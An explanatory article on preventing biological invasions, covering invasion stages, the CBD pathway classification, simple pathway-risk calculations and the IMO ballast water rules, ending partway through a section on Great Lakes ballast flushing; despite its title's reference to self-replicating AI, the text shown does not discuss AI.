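# Preventing biological invasions: pathways, border inspection and ballast water rules, and what they suggest for self-replicating AI

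## How does a species become an invader, and where can it be stopped?

A biological invasion occurs when people carry a species outside its natural range and it settles and spreads there. People have moved some species deliberately, as crops, garden plants, pets or game, and others without noticing, in soil, cargo and the water that ships take on for balance. The broadest recent summary of the evidence is *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), produced for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature for governments. It reports more than 37,000 alien species with established populations worldwide, of which more than 3,500 have documented harmful effects.

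### Alien, established, invasive

An alien species is one present in a region because of human action, whether or not anyone intended it. A bird that flies across a strait on its own counts as native on the far shore, but the same bird released from an aviary there is alien. IPBES's *Glossary* extends the term to seeds, eggs and any other part of an organism that could survive and reproduce. This matters because seed in a boot tread is much harder to spot than a live animal.

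Ecologists call an alien species casual if it persists only because new individuals keep arriving. An established species sustains its population without new arrivals, even through the region's normal extremes of climate.

Ecologists still disagree about when to call an established alien species "invasive". One definition covers any alien that spreads rapidly over substantial distances, whether or not it causes harm. The other covers only aliens that harm the environment, the economy or health, and Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, list the Convention on Biological Diversity and the World Trade Organization among its supporters. Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024) left the word out of their headings because of this dispute when they sorted the field's hypotheses into themes in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion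 science*. Law and policy mostly define an invasive species as an alien species that spreads and causes damage.

A species is counted as invasive only after someone has studied it and found damage, so the count lags behind the real number. Roy and colleagues class 22% of established alien invertebrates as invasive, against 6% of established alien plants, and they expect the true numbers to be higher. Harm also depends on the place. The sea walnut, a kind of comb jelly, ate so much of the Black Sea's zooplankton that it helped cause the decline of the anchovy there, but nothing similar has happened in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. A species with no record of harm may still do damage in a place it has not yet reached, which is one reason to be wary of any system that relies only on lists of species known to be harmful.

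Two more terms describe how species travel. A pathway is the route, together with the human activity that creates it, by which species reach a new region: shipping, say, or the pet trade. A vector is the physical carrier on that route. Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl (2011), in *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success*, draw the same line between the process and the means of dispersal. One pathway can involve several vectors. A cargo ship carries organisms in its ballast tanks, on its hull and inside its containers, and a rule that deals with one of these leaves the others open. (Ecologists sort pathways into six categories, from deliberate release to unaided spread out of a neighbouring invaded region.)

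### From a European harbour to the Great Lakes

Most ecologists divide an invasion into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. To move from one stage to the next, a species has to get past barriers, including geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction and dispersal. One example is the zebra mussel, *Dreissena polymorpha*, a freshwater mussel about the size of a fingernail. It is native to the waters around the Black and Caspian Seas and had spread through much of Europe before it reached North America in the 1980s.

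The first stage was transport. A ship that sails without a full cargo pumps water into its tanks to stay stable, and water from a European harbour can contain mussel larvae too small to see. A freshwater animal cannot cross the Atlantic on its own, but a ship can carry it across in a tank of fresh water in a week or two.

Introduction, or arrival, happened when a ship reached a Great Lakes port and pumped out its ballast to make room for cargo. A garden plant or caged animal would still have had to get past a fence or cage, but the mussel went straight into the harbour with the ballast water.

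The next stage was establishment, where many arrivals fail. The larvae had to find tolerable water and something hard to settle on, and enough of them had to grow up near one another to breed, since zebra mussels shed their eggs and sperm into open water. A handful of larvae from one ship would probably have died out, but repeated discharges from many ships gave the species many attempts. This is why the number and frequency of arrivals, which ecologists call propagule pressure, matter so much to prevention.

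Currents then carried the next generation of larvae along the lakes, and boats carried attached adults to waters that the currents did not reach. The mussel is now widespread in the Great Lakes. Roy and colleagues link it to botulinum toxin moving up the food chain, which has killed waterfowl, and to cuts that swimmers and commercial fishers get from its shells.

Few species complete every stage of invasion. Birds are the best-recorded vertebrate invaders. Of 971 bird species that people are known to have introduced to at least one place between 1500 and 2000, 37% established a population, according to a count cited by Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues. This figure should not be applied to accidental arrivals, because people usually released birds on purpose, often with care, and recorded the releases. Nobody recorded the larvae that died in the harbour, so the failure rate for most stowaways is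 unknown.

*Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* notes that the four-stage scheme covers failed invasions and populations that boom and then collapse, but does not describe the mechanisms that carry a species from one stage to the next or hold it back. *The spread of non‐native species* adds that ecologists have no widely accepted threshold for "spread", so managers tend to treat a species as either spreading or not, which is a poor guide to where limited money should go. A species can also take decades to move between stages. A small alien clam in the western United States stayed local and scarce for more than 50 years, until the European shore crab, another alien, reduced the numbers of a native clam that had been competing with it. The alien clam's population then grew rapidly. The scheme is still useful to regulators because it separates the points at which different people can act.

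### Why the later stages are harder

IPBES describes an invasion curve, on which eradication becomes less probable and more costly as a species spreads. Larvae in a ballast tank are confined to one known container, which a crew can treat before the ship docks. A few years later the same species may cover the bed of a lake and be spreading into the rivers that drain it, and eradication then requires finding and killing nearly every individual faster than the survivors breed. Roy and colleagues report 1,550 documented eradication attempts on 998 islands over the past century, 88% of them successful, and a few successes at larger scale, such as the removal of the muskrat and the coypu from the United Kingdom. But the island attempts were mostly on vertebrates, which the surrounding sea kept from spreading, and people tend to attempt eradication where they see a chance of success. Plants are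 harder to eradicate because their seeds can lie dormant in the soil for years. In the sea, Roy and colleagues found no fully successful eradication of any established invader.

### Before the border, at the border, after the border

Governments can act before, at or after the border, and these three points correspond roughly to the stages of invasion. Measures before the border target transport. An exporter treats a cargo, or a ship's crew treats or exchanges the ballast water, before the organisms arrive. Measures at the border target introduction. Officers inspect goods, vehicles and passengers, quarantine some and turn others away. After the border, governments monitor for new outbreaks, respond to them quickly and, if that fails, try to contain them.

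Stopping the zebra mussel before the border would have meant replacing or treating the ballast water during the voyage, and stopping it at the border would have meant checking the tanks before the ship was allowed to discharge. After the border, the remaining options were to survey harbours and to clean boats travelling between lakes. Surveys can find a new colony while it is still small, whereas boat cleaning is meant to keep the mussel out of a second lake once it is permanently established in the first.

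Controls before, at and after the border each have a weakness. Measures before the border depend on people whom the importing country does not employ and may not be able to check. At the border, international trade has grown nearly tenfold in fifty years, and Roy and colleagues judge that inspection and other border measures have not kept pace and that further growth could soon overwhelm most countries' capacity. Measures after the border become harder as a species spreads, as the invasion curve shows. A pest that settles in a country with weak controls can also spread to others, yet according to the same assessment, 83% of countries have no national legislation aimed specifically at invasive alien species, and 45% spend nothing on managing them.

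### Named species or whole pathways

Governments must also decide whether to target particular species or the routes they travel. In species-based prevention, officials judge that a certain beetle, weed or fish is dangerous, and they ban it, search for it, or require exporters to certify that a cargo is free of it. Pathway-based prevention applies to whatever travels along a route. A rule that every ship must treat its ballast water would have stopped zebra mussel larvae even if no official had heard of the zebra mussel.

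A measure can target either a species or a pathway, and either kind can be applied before or after the border. Refusing an import permit for a listed aquarium fish targets a species before the border, while heat-treating all wooden pallets targets a pathway before the border. Cleaning boats between lakes also targets a pathway, but long after a species has crossed the border.

The case for managing pathways rather than individual species rests largely on how little is known about the species. Officials can only list those that somebody has described and suspects of being harmful, and for some groups that is a small share of what travels. Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues call microbes, including those that cause plant and animal disease, arguably the most poorly documented of all invaders, and often nobody can tell whether a microbe is native or alien where it is found. Generic measures also work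 against species other than the pest that prompted them. Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl give the examples of cleaning machinery and hulls and exchanging ballast water, which reduce the number of arriving organisms of any species.

Species lists are still useful alongside pathway rules. A pathway rule imposes costs on every shipper, including the many whose cargo is clean, and it works only as well as the treatment does. In the pet and garden trades, the living organism is the merchandise, so nobody can treat the consignment to kill everything in it, and governments have to decide whether to let that species in. The suitable approach therefore depends roughly on the type of organism. Plants and vertebrates have mostly arrived because somebody wanted them, while invertebrates, algae, fungi and microbes have mostly arrived accidentally with goods or vehicles, and for these the route is often the only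 thing a government can regulate in advance. Neither approach does much about a species that spreads by itself from an invaded neighbouring country.

In practice governments mix the two. Australia and New Zealand single out the brown marmorated stink bug, an insect that damages crops, but manage it through the pathways that bring it. Roy and colleagues cite a fall in the number of stink bugs found on arriving goods as evidence that pathway management works. It probably is, but the same passage counts higher interception rates elsewhere as a success of border controls. Interceptions depend on both how many insects arrive and how well officials search, so a change in the numbers means little without a record of the searching.

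### What international law allows

A country is not free to close any pathway it likes, because most pathways are also trade. Three agreements set the terms:

- The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, in force since 1995 among members of the World Trade Organization, allows a country to restrict imports to protect human, animal or plant health, and to go beyond international standards in doing so, but demands that the restriction rest on a risk assessment.
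- The International Plant Protection Convention allows countries to inspect, treat or refuse plants and plant products, demands that they show a technical justification for doing so, and issues the plant health standards that the WTO recognises.
- The Convention on Biological Diversity demands, in Article 8(h), that its parties as far as possible keep out, control or eradicate alien species that threaten ecosystems, habitats or species, and allows each of them to choose the means.

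The Convention on Biological Diversity and the World Trade Organization's sanitary and phytosanitary agreement differ somewhat on how much evidence a country needs before it restricts a species. In 2002, governments adopted fifteen guiding principles in the Convention's decision *Alien species that threaten ecosystems, habitats or species*. The first is that they should take a precautionary approach because pathways and impacts are so unpredictable. The principles are not binding, but the trade agreement is, and it requires an importing country to produce evidence of risk, which is hard to do for a species that has never invaded anywhere. Where the evidence is insufficient, a country may still impose a provisional restriction, provided that it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

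The trade agreement presumes that a measure is lawful if it conforms to a recognised international standard, so a country that adopts one does not have to defend its own risk assessment against each trading partner. This makes it easier to regulate pathways that have a standard, such as wood packaging. For others, governments had to build the rules separately. The 2002 decision noted gaps in the international framework and urged the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, to finish a treaty on ballast water and to develop ways of limiting the organisms that travel on hulls. The ballast water treaty was adopted in 2004 and came into force in 2017.

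In 2022, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. Its Target 6 commits them to manage introduction pathways and, by 2030, to at least halve the rate at which known or potential invaders arrive and establish. In *Invasive alien species* (2024), they recognised an urgent need to implement the target.

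## How are pathways classified, and how is the risk of one estimated?

Governments that promise to manage pathways need an agreed list of them. The usual starting point is a scheme that the ecologist Philip Hulme and colleagues proposed in 2008. It groups pathways into six categories under three mechanisms: people import a commodity, a ship or other vehicle arrives, or a species spreads naturally from a region where it is already alien.

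| Mechanism | Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import of a commodity | Release | People import a species and put it into the wild on purpose | Fish that anglers' clubs stock in a lake |
| Import of a commodity | Escape | People import a species to keep it confined, and it gets out | The alga *Caulerpa taxifolia*, from an aquarium in Monaco into the Mediterranean |
| Import of a commodity | Contaminant | A species travels by accident in or on the goods it lives on | Fire ants, in soil that came with farm shipments from South America to the United States |
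| Arrival of a vehicle | Stowaway | A species travels by accident on a vehicle or its equipment | Zebra mussel larvae in ballast water |
| Natural spread | Corridor | A species moves by itself along a route that people built | Red Sea fish that swim through the Suez Canal |
| Natural spread | Unaided | A species moves by itself from a region where it is already alien | The American ruddy duck, which reached Spain from other European countries |

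Each category except unaided spread corresponds to somebody who can act. A government can require a permit from anyone who wants to stock a lake, secure enclosures from a zoo, clean goods from an exporter, treated ballast water from a shipping line and a barrier from a canal builder. With unaided spread, the people who could have prevented it were in another country, often years earlier. Essl's 2015 review of pathway research accordingly counts five pathways of introduction and treats unaided spread as an addition.

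In 2014 the six categories became the basis of an international standard, set out in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Pathways of introduction of invasive alien species, their prioritization and management*. The standard divides them into 44 sub-categories: eight kinds of release, twelve of escape, ten of contaminant, eleven of stowaway, two of corridor and one of unaided spread. It was meant to provide a common vocabulary, since each database of alien species had its own. One European database had a pathway called "vessels", which could mean ballast water, hulls or several other things, and a pathway called "leisure", which covered both pet fish and tourists' luggage.

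### The decision key

*Guidance for interpretation of CBD categories on introduction pathways* (Harrower, Scalera and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Commission, contains a key that leads an assessor to one of the six categories in at most three questions.

The assessor first asks whether people transported the species to the new region or it travelled under its own power. If it travelled by itself, the category is corridor if it used a human-built canal, tunnel or bridge, and unaided if it did not.

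If people transported the species, the assessor asks whether they meant to. A deliberate import is a release if the importers meant the species for the wild, and an escape if they meant it for a garden, cage or tank. An accidental import is a contaminant if the species has an ecological tie to the goods it came with, such as feeding on them, and a stowaway if it doesn't.

The assessor asks further questions to identify the sub-category. For the zebra mussel, the assessor finds that people carried it by accident, that it was not associated with the cargo, that it travelled by ship, and that it was in the ballast water rather than on the hull.

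A species that arrives by several routes must be run through the key separately for each one. *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, a preprint by Canavan, Avery and colleagues, describes zebra mussels that reached pet shops across the United States on "moss balls", clumps of green algae that dealers had shipped from Ukraine for aquariums. The mussel is a contaminant on that route, and no ballast water rule would have stopped it.

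### Overlaps, disagreements and gaps

Critics mostly accept the six categories and object to the sub-categories. Faulkner (2020) lists five criteria in *Classifying the introduction pathways of alien species*. The categories of a good scheme should be about as detailed as the available data, correspond to specific interventions, apply to all kinds of species and regions, have similar levels of detail, and be easy to tell apart. Faulkner finds that the main categories meet all five criteria but the sub-categories meet few.

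*Applying the Convention on Biological Diversity Pathway Classification to alien species* (Pergl, Brundu and colleagues, 2020) reports the fullest trial of the sub-categories. Specialists identified the pathways of 4,169 species in a European database, and a second specialist reviewed each decision. The trial found that some sub-categories overlap and others are broad. "Contaminant on plants" could easily include "contaminant nursery material", which is a separate entry. "Timber trade" covers logs, furniture, sawdust and firewood. "Seed contaminant" combines weeds in seed for sowing, which go straight into the ground, with weeds in grain for milling, which mostly do not.

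Some disagreements were about the main categories. Specialists agreed that a species that cannot survive without the goods is a contaminant and that one with no tie to them is a stowaway, but they differed over species in between. Pergl and colleagues settle such cases by asking whether the material that carried the species was itself for sale. By that rule, a beetle inside a log for a sawmill is a contaminant, and the same beetle inside a wooden pallet is a stowaway. The distinction makes some practical sense, though it looks odd biologically, because the sawmill's supplier sells the log, while the pallet only holds other goods.

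They also differed over how to classify aquarium fish that owners tip into a pond. Under the guidance, the category depends on why the fish were imported, so these fish count as escapes. Pergl and colleagues would rather call them releases, because deliberate dumping by owners needs a different remedy from leaks in a dealer's tanks. Governments can use public campaigns to try to persuade owners not to dump fish, while for escapes they rely more on codes of conduct for the trade and limits on imports. Even so, Pergl and colleagues warn that a hasty change to the scheme could cause more confusion than it removed.

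Missing records are a more serious problem than unclear definitions. The specialists found no evidence of any pathway for 387 of the 4,169 species. Of these, 327 were fungi and other microbes, or 58% of the microbes they examined. For many insects, they inferred the pathway from the biology of the insect and its host plant, and officials had intercepted only a few of these insects on the supposed route. Pergl and colleagues therefore think it likely that they undercounted stowaways among insects and other land arthropods. Their species were also not a random sample, because the trial concentrated on those whose old database entries did not fit the new scheme.

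Canavan and colleagues argue that most schemes and laws do not separate a species' entry into a region (its primary pathway) from its later movement within the region (its secondary pathway), though the two need different measures. Fire ants entered the United States in soil, but have since spread on floodwater and in hay bales, where port inspectors will not find them. Whether a movement counts as entry depends on which border is meant. A beetle that moves from France to Germany crosses a national border but not the European Union's external border. Pergl and colleagues recorded entry and later spread separately while using the Convention's categories, so assessors can make the distinction within the existing scheme.

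On balance, there is a good case for keeping the scheme. Its six categories are enough to show who has to act, and a shared vocabulary lets researchers compare databases, which matters more than perfecting every entry. Pergl and colleagues recommend clearer descriptions and a few splits, such as dividing seed for sowing from seed for processing. Faulkner suggests that a hybrid model might be best. The sub-categories are most useful where each matches a separate control measure, as with ballast water and hulls. Counts of species per sub-category are weaker evidence because they depend heavily on what people happened to record.

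### From a category to an estimate of risk

Classifying pathways does not show which one to deal with first. European Union law requires member states to analyse the accidental pathways of the species on the EU's list of invasive aliens, and to adopt action plans for the priority ones. A pathway qualifies only if at least one listed species uses it, so the rules miss pathways used only by unlisted species. Pergl and colleagues did not rank pathways, because they lacked sound data on how many organisms each one brings.

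The number of species on a pathway is a poor substitute for that figure. Species that arrive by several pathways are more likely to harm the ecosystems they enter, and *Troubling travellers* (Pergl, 2017) suggests that higher propagule pressure may explain this. A pathway that brings one species ten thousand times a year can pose a greater risk than one that brings a hundred species once each.

Analysts estimate a pathway's risk by multiplying a series of quantities. The following example, for one insect pest on imported potted plants, uses only invented numbers.

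1. Volume of traffic. Importers bring in 50,000 crates of plants a year.
2. Approach rate, the share of arriving items that carry the pest before any inspection. It is 2%, so 1,000 crates carry the insect.
3. Survival in transit. In a tenth of those crates the insect is still alive and able to breed, which leaves 100 live arrivals.
4. Chance of establishment. Each live arrival has a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding a lasting population.
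5. Harm. An established population would do $20 million of damage.

For the fourth step, let *q* be the chance that a single arrival succeeds and *N* the number of arrivals. One arrival fails with probability 1 − *q*, and if the arrivals are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* = 0.001 and *N* = 100, this chance is 9.5%, and 9.5% of $20 million is an expected loss of $1.9 million for each year of trade.

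Deaths on the voyage are easy to count twice. If officials counted only living insects when they measured the approach rate, the figure already reflects those deaths, and step 3 must be left out. If they counted dead insects as well, or measured infestation where the exporter packed the crates, step 3 is necessary.

Customs offices usually know the volume of traffic well. Approach rate, survival, establishment and harm are much less certain. The chance of establishment is the hardest to estimate, because hardly anyone records arrivals that fail. Analysts judge it from whether the climate suits the pest, whether its host plants grow near the port and what it has done elsewhere. If all four quantities were too high by a factor of three, the final estimate would be about 80 times too high. Such estimates are therefore more useful for comparing pathways assessed in the same way than for predicting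 losses in dollars.

### Why halving arrivals may change little

The formula gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The table shows the chance of establishment within a year, still with *q* = 0.001, before and after a measure that halves arrivals.

| Live arrivals a year | Chance of establishment | Chance after halving arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% |
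| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

If an invasion again costs $20 million, halving arrivals on the quiet pathway nearly halves the risk and saves about $0.9 million a year in expected damage. Halving them on the busy pathway keeps out 5,000 live arrivals instead of 50 but saves only about $0.13 million a year. To bring the busy pathway's risk below 10%, arrivals would have to fall to about 105 a year, a reduction of nearly 99%.

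The risk also depends on the period considered. A pathway with 100 live arrivals a year delivers 3,000 in thirty years, and the chance of at least one success over that time is 95%. Halving the arrivals lowers it to 78%, a much smaller proportional reduction than over one year. The pest needs 1,000 arrivals on average before one succeeds, so halving the traffic doubles the expected wait. On the quiet pathway the wait rises from ten years to twenty, which may be worth paying for. On the busy one it rises from about five weeks to ten.

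A real pathway carries many species, some common and some rare. Suppose that 100 rare species each arrive 100 times a year and ten common ones each arrive 10,000 times. The formula predicts 19.5 new species in the year, and 14.8 if all arrivals halve, a fall of 24%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the rare species. On an old trade route, the common species that can establish have probably done so already. Those still to come are mostly rare, so a partial measure does more good than this example implies. A new trading partner, however, brings new common species.

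### When small groups die out

The formula treats each arrival as a separate attempt with the same chance of success, however many others arrive with it. For many species this is wrong, because individuals do worse in a very small population than in a larger one. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. A lone insect may never meet a mate, and a few plants may attract no pollinators. Animals that hunt or defend themselves in groups also suffer when the group is too small. If the effect is strong, a population below a threshold size tends to shrink until it disappears.

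This makes partial measures more effective than the simple formula implies. Suppose that each infested crate holds four beetles, equally likely to be male or female, and that a treatment kills 90% of them at random. Before treatment, 87.5% of the crates hold at least one beetle of each sex. Afterwards only 2.7% do. The treatment has removed 90% of the beetles but 97% of the crates that could start a population. (These numbers are again illustrative, and they assume that beetles from different crates never meet.)

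The risk depends on how arrivals are grouped as well as how many there are. A hundred beetles that emerge together in one warehouse are more likely to find mates than a hundred that emerge singly across a country. But beetles that arrive together face the same weather, and one cold week can kill them all, whereas arrivals spread over many months are more likely to include some that come at a good time. Which pattern is more dangerous depends on whether a shortage of mates or bad conditions limits the pest more.

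Some species largely avoid the problem of finding a mate. Many aphids reproduce without mating, some plants fertilise themselves, and a female beetle that mated before the voyage can start a population alone. The simple formula is more accurate for these species, and a treatment that leaves a few survivors gives less protection against them.

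## How do the ballast water rules work, and have they reduced invasions?

Ballast water brought the zebra mussel to North America, and it is one of the few pathways for accidental invasions with its own treaty. Since September 2024, almost every ship under that treaty has had to limit the number of living organisms in the water it pumps out. The clearest evidence that ballast controls prevent invasions comes from an older, simpler rule for ships entering the Great Lakes.

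### What survives in a ballast tank

An empty ship needs ballast for stability and to keep its propeller submerged. Ships arrive empty at ports that export ore, coal or grain, so these ports receive a great deal of ballast water. The largest ore carriers each bring tens of thousands of cubic metres.

Gratings over the intakes keep out large fish but let through plankton, larvae, bacteria and mud. The tanks are dark, so algae cannot grow and the animals that eat them starve. Most of the plankton dies within days or weeks, which makes a short voyage riskier than a long one. But some algae and small crustaceans form cysts or resting eggs that sink into the mud and can hatch months or years later. Pumps cannot reach the last of the water and mud, so a tank the crew regards as empty may still contain living organisms.

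### Replacing the water at sea

The Ballast Water Management Convention, in force since 8 September 2017, contains two standards. The older, D-1, requires a ship to replace at least 95% of its ballast, by volume, with water from the open sea. The exchange releases coastal organisms where few of them can live, and the oceanic organisms taken on in their place rarely do well in a harbour.

The crew can empty a tank and refill it, or pump sea water through it until three times its volume has passed. If the incoming water mixes evenly with the old, the share of old water left after pumping through *V* tank volumes is e^(−*V*), so three volumes leave about 5%. In real tanks, water mixes poorly around corners and frames, and organisms often collect there or in the mud, so replacing 95% of the water does not always remove 95% of the organisms.

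D-1 also depends on the ship's route. The conditions are in the treaty's technical annex, and a revised draft is attached to the International Maritime Organization's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-fourth session* (2026). A ship should exchange its ballast at least 200 nautical miles from land, in water at least 200 metres deep, or, if that is impossible, at least 50 nautical miles from land at the same depth. But it need not change course or delay its voyage to do this, and the captain may skip the exchange if it would endanger the ship. A ship that trades between neighbouring ports may never reach suitable water, unless a government has designated an exchange area closer to land.

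### Limiting what comes out

D-2, the newer standard, limits the organisms in the discharge and leaves the method to the shipowner.

| What an inspector would count | Limit in discharged water |
|---|---|
| Organisms at least 50 micrometres across at their narrowest, including most animal plankton and zebra mussel larvae | Fewer than 10 viable organisms per cubic metre |
| Organisms from 10 up to 50 micrometres across, mostly algae | Fewer than 10 viable organisms per millilitre |
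| Toxic cholera bacteria (types O1 and O139) | Less than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 millilitres, or per gram of animal plankton |
| *Escherichia coli* | Less than 250 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |
| Intestinal enterococci | Less than 100 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |

A viable organism is one that can still reproduce, and a colony-forming unit is roughly one live bacterium that grows into a colony in the laboratory. The limits on the three bacteria are meant to protect human health. Most other organisms under 10 micrometres have no limit, including many microbes that infect fish and shellfish.

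The first limit is per cubic metre and the second is per millilitre, so the second allows a million times as many organisms in the same volume of water. A ship that only just complies could release nearly 100,000 of the larger organisms and nearly 100 billion of the smaller ones when it discharges 10,000 cubic metres. Many of these would die in the new port, and others would belong to species already there. D-2 therefore reduces propagule pressure but does not eliminate it.

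Whether D-2 is stricter than D-1 depends on how many organisms the ship took in, because D-1 removes a fixed share of them whereas D-2 sets the same ceiling for every ship. If harbour water held 1,000 large organisms per cubic metre (an invented figure), a perfect 95% exchange would leave 50, at least five times what D-2 allows. If it held only 100, exchange would leave five, which is within the limit. The gain from D-2 is therefore greatest where the intake water contains the most organisms.

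Ships built from 8 September 2017 had to meet the D-2 standard from the start. Older ships could go on exchanging water until a scheduled survey, and the last of them had to switch by 8 September 2024. Treatment systems work on any route, so the change closed the gap for short coastal voyages. Exchange needed little more than pumps, but treatment depends on complex equipment and a crew that can keep it running. Exchange is now mainly a fallback for when the equipment fails.

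### How treatment works, and why muddy water defeats it

Most treatment systems begin with a filter that catches larger organisms and sediment as the ship takes in water, and the crew washes them back into the same harbour. A second step treats what passes through the filter. Some systems use ultraviolet light, which damages the organisms' genetic material so that they cannot reproduce, and usually repeat the treatment at discharge. Others use electrochlorination, in which an electric current turns some of the salt in sea water into chlorine compounds that kill organisms in the tank. The crew neutralises any leftover chlorine before discharge.

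Mud interferes with each of these steps. It clogs the filter, so water flows too slowly to keep up with cargo unloading. Suspended particles and dissolved organic matter absorb ultraviolet light before it reaches the organisms. Organic matter also uses up chlorine, and Norway has given the IMO measurements of how much oxidant natural waters consume this way. Fresh water contains too little salt for electrochlorination to make chlorine, unless the ship carries its own salt.

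Many large ports lie in muddy river mouths. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents shipowners, acknowledges that ballast water treatment systems can become temporarily unavailable in such water. A captain whose filter is blocked can wait, which costs money, or let the water bypass the system. After a bypass, the crew has to replace the untreated water at sea and clean the system before discharging at the next port.

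Governments and industry disagree about what should happen when a ship's treatment system does not work properly. In 2026, South Korea and others asked IMO to simplify the bypass and cleaning procedures and make its interim guidance permanent. ICS and other shipping bodies wanted IMO to state that ports could not require shore-based treatment for a ship that already had a system on board. China wanted better technical standards for shore-based facilities, so that ports could take over when a ship's system failed. The committee found too little support to revise the guidance at that session. The dispute is partly about who should bear the burden, since a lenient rule leaves the receiving port with the risk of an invasion, while a strict one can delay a ship that has bought the required equipment and run it correctly.

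A smaller problem is that chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products, some of them toxic. In 2026 the expert group that reviews these systems for IMO drew attention to seafarers' growing combined exposure to chemicals that may cause cancer or harm reproduction, and recommended protective equipment.

### Records, surveys and inspections

According to IMCA (2024), a trade association for marine contractors, a ship must have a ballast water management plan, keep a record book, and treat or exchange its ballast water to the required standard. The plan sets out how that particular ship's crew will manage ballast and mud, and names the officer responsible. The crew records every ballast operation in the book, which may be electronic since October 2025 under amendments collected in IMO's *Ballast Water Management Convention and BWMS Code* (2025). Entries must stay on board for two years,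 and the company must then keep them for three more.

The state where a ship is registered, its flag state, approves the plan and the treatment system. It also surveys ships of 400 gross tonnage and above, or appoints a private firm to do so. A port state checks the flag state's work. Its officers may inspect the record book of any ship in port covered by the treaty, copy entries for use in court, and sample the discharge.

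Sampling the water is harder than checking a logbook because the limit for large organisms is so low. Suppose a ship discharges 20 large organisms per cubic metre, twice the limit, and an inspector samples 100 litres, or a tenth of a cubic metre. The sample will contain two organisms on average, but if they are scattered at random, it will contain none about one time in seven. A ship at half the limit has a 39% chance of yielding at least one organism, which is enough to fail. With a full cubic metre, the ship over the limit would pass only about once in 200 tests, and the compliant ship would fail about once in 30. But someone would have to filter that much water on a working ship and judge under a microscope which organisms are viable. Port inspectors therefore start with the paperwork, which shows whether the crew ran the treatment system but not whether it worked.

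### The phase without penalties and the 2026 revision

IMO began an "experience-building phase" when the treaty came into force. During this phase, governments collect data and, in principle, do not penalise a ship for exceeding the D-2 discharge limits if the sample result is the only fault and the crew has correctly installed, run and maintained an approved system. This encouraged owners to install equipment early but weakened enforcement.

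The phase has revealed problems in daily operation. BIMCO, another shipowners' body, and other industry groups surveyed their members and reported persistent operational, environmental and enforcement difficulties, according to IMO. INTERTANKO, which represents tanker owners, has compiled a database of ports with difficult water and reports continuing trouble with treatment systems around the world. The owners who supplied this evidence stand to gain from looser rules, but their complaint is credible because the systems fail in muddy water for mechanical reasons.

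Australia ran a more direct test, measuring whether 30 ships discharging in its ports in 2025 met D-2 and asking their crews about training. IMO's report describes the project but does not give the pass rate. A sample of 30 ships would also give only a rough estimate. If 80% had passed, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from roughly 61% to 92%.

The resulting amendments address weaknesses that governments saw in the rules. Crews would have to log maintenance of the treatment system and keep evidence that officers know their duties, and each ship's plan would have to cover what to do when treatment fails. The larger change is that surveyors would check at intermediate and renewal surveys that the system still meets the D-2 standard, and would sample every year for leftover treatment chemicals. At present, a ship undergoes a commissioning test when it installs a system,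 but the system can then deteriorate for years. The amendments would also let a ship that has operated in difficult water discharge that water without meeting the standard, either on the high seas or in an area that a port state has designated.

IMO's environment committee approved these amendments in spring 2026 and sent them forward for adoption at its next meeting, held from 30 November to 4 December (IMO, *MEPC 84th session*, 2026). Delegates were expected to adopt the revised annex there (PortNews, *IMO chief tells delegates to deliver global greenhouse gas measure*, 2026). They reportedly did so, with entry into force expected on 1 May 2029. ICS had earlier anticipated autumn 2028.

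The experience-building phase is to end only when both the treaty amendments and a revised code for approving treatment systems take effect. The committee could not finish the code in spring 2026, after test laboratories and manufacturers objected to parts of the proposed approval tests. The laboratories argued that they could not reliably reproduce the densities of organisms the draft required in test water. These tests matter because a system approved in clean water with few organisms may not work in a busy estuary.

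### The separate rules in the United States

The United States has not joined the treaty, and ships that trade there have to satisfy a second set of rules. The Coast Guard's 2012 regulations set limits close to D-2 but require equipment that the Coast Guard has approved. The Coast Guard also counts all living organisms, while the IMO counts only viable ones, meaning those that can reproduce. Ultraviolet light can leave algae alive but unable to multiply, so water treated with it may meet the treaty's standard but fail the American test. Manufacturers of ultraviolet systems often have to use a higher dose, and therefore more power, for American ports.

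The Environmental Protection Agency regulates the same discharges under the Clean Water Act. Its 2013 permit required some ships bound for the Great Lakes to exchange or flush their tanks with salt water in addition to treating the ballast. In 2018 Congress passed a law to merge the overlapping rules, under which the agency sets the standards and the Coast Guard enforces them. The agency issued its standards in 2024, but the older requirements continue until the Coast Guard's new regulations apply.

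### The Great Lakes before and after flushing

The Great Lakes offer the best test of whether ballast rules reduce invasions. The modern St Lawrence Seaway opened the lakes to large ocean-going ships in 1959. From then until 2006, researchers found a newly established alien species every six to seven months on average. *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion* (Ricciardi and MacIsaac, 2022) attributes 65% of the invasions since the Seaway opened to ballast water from transoceanic ships.

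In 1993, Canada and the United States began requiring ships bound for the Great Lakes to exchange fresh ballast for salt water at sea. The rule failed because most vessels entering the lakes were full of cargo and declared that they had no ballast on board, so it did not cover them. Their tanks still held some water and mud. After unloading at one lake port, they took on lake water, which mixed with the residue. When they loaded grain or ore at another port, they pumped out the mixture, along with any foreign organisms in it.

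Canada extended the duty to these ships in 2006, and the United States did so in 2008. Crews had to flush nearly empty tanks by letting ocean water wash around in them before pumping it out, which left the residue salty. Freshwater organisms generally die in sea water, and the marine organisms that replace them generally die in a lake. All ocean traffic enters through one river, so inspectors were able to board every ship. They could check compliance with a salinity meter, which is much faster than counting live plankton.

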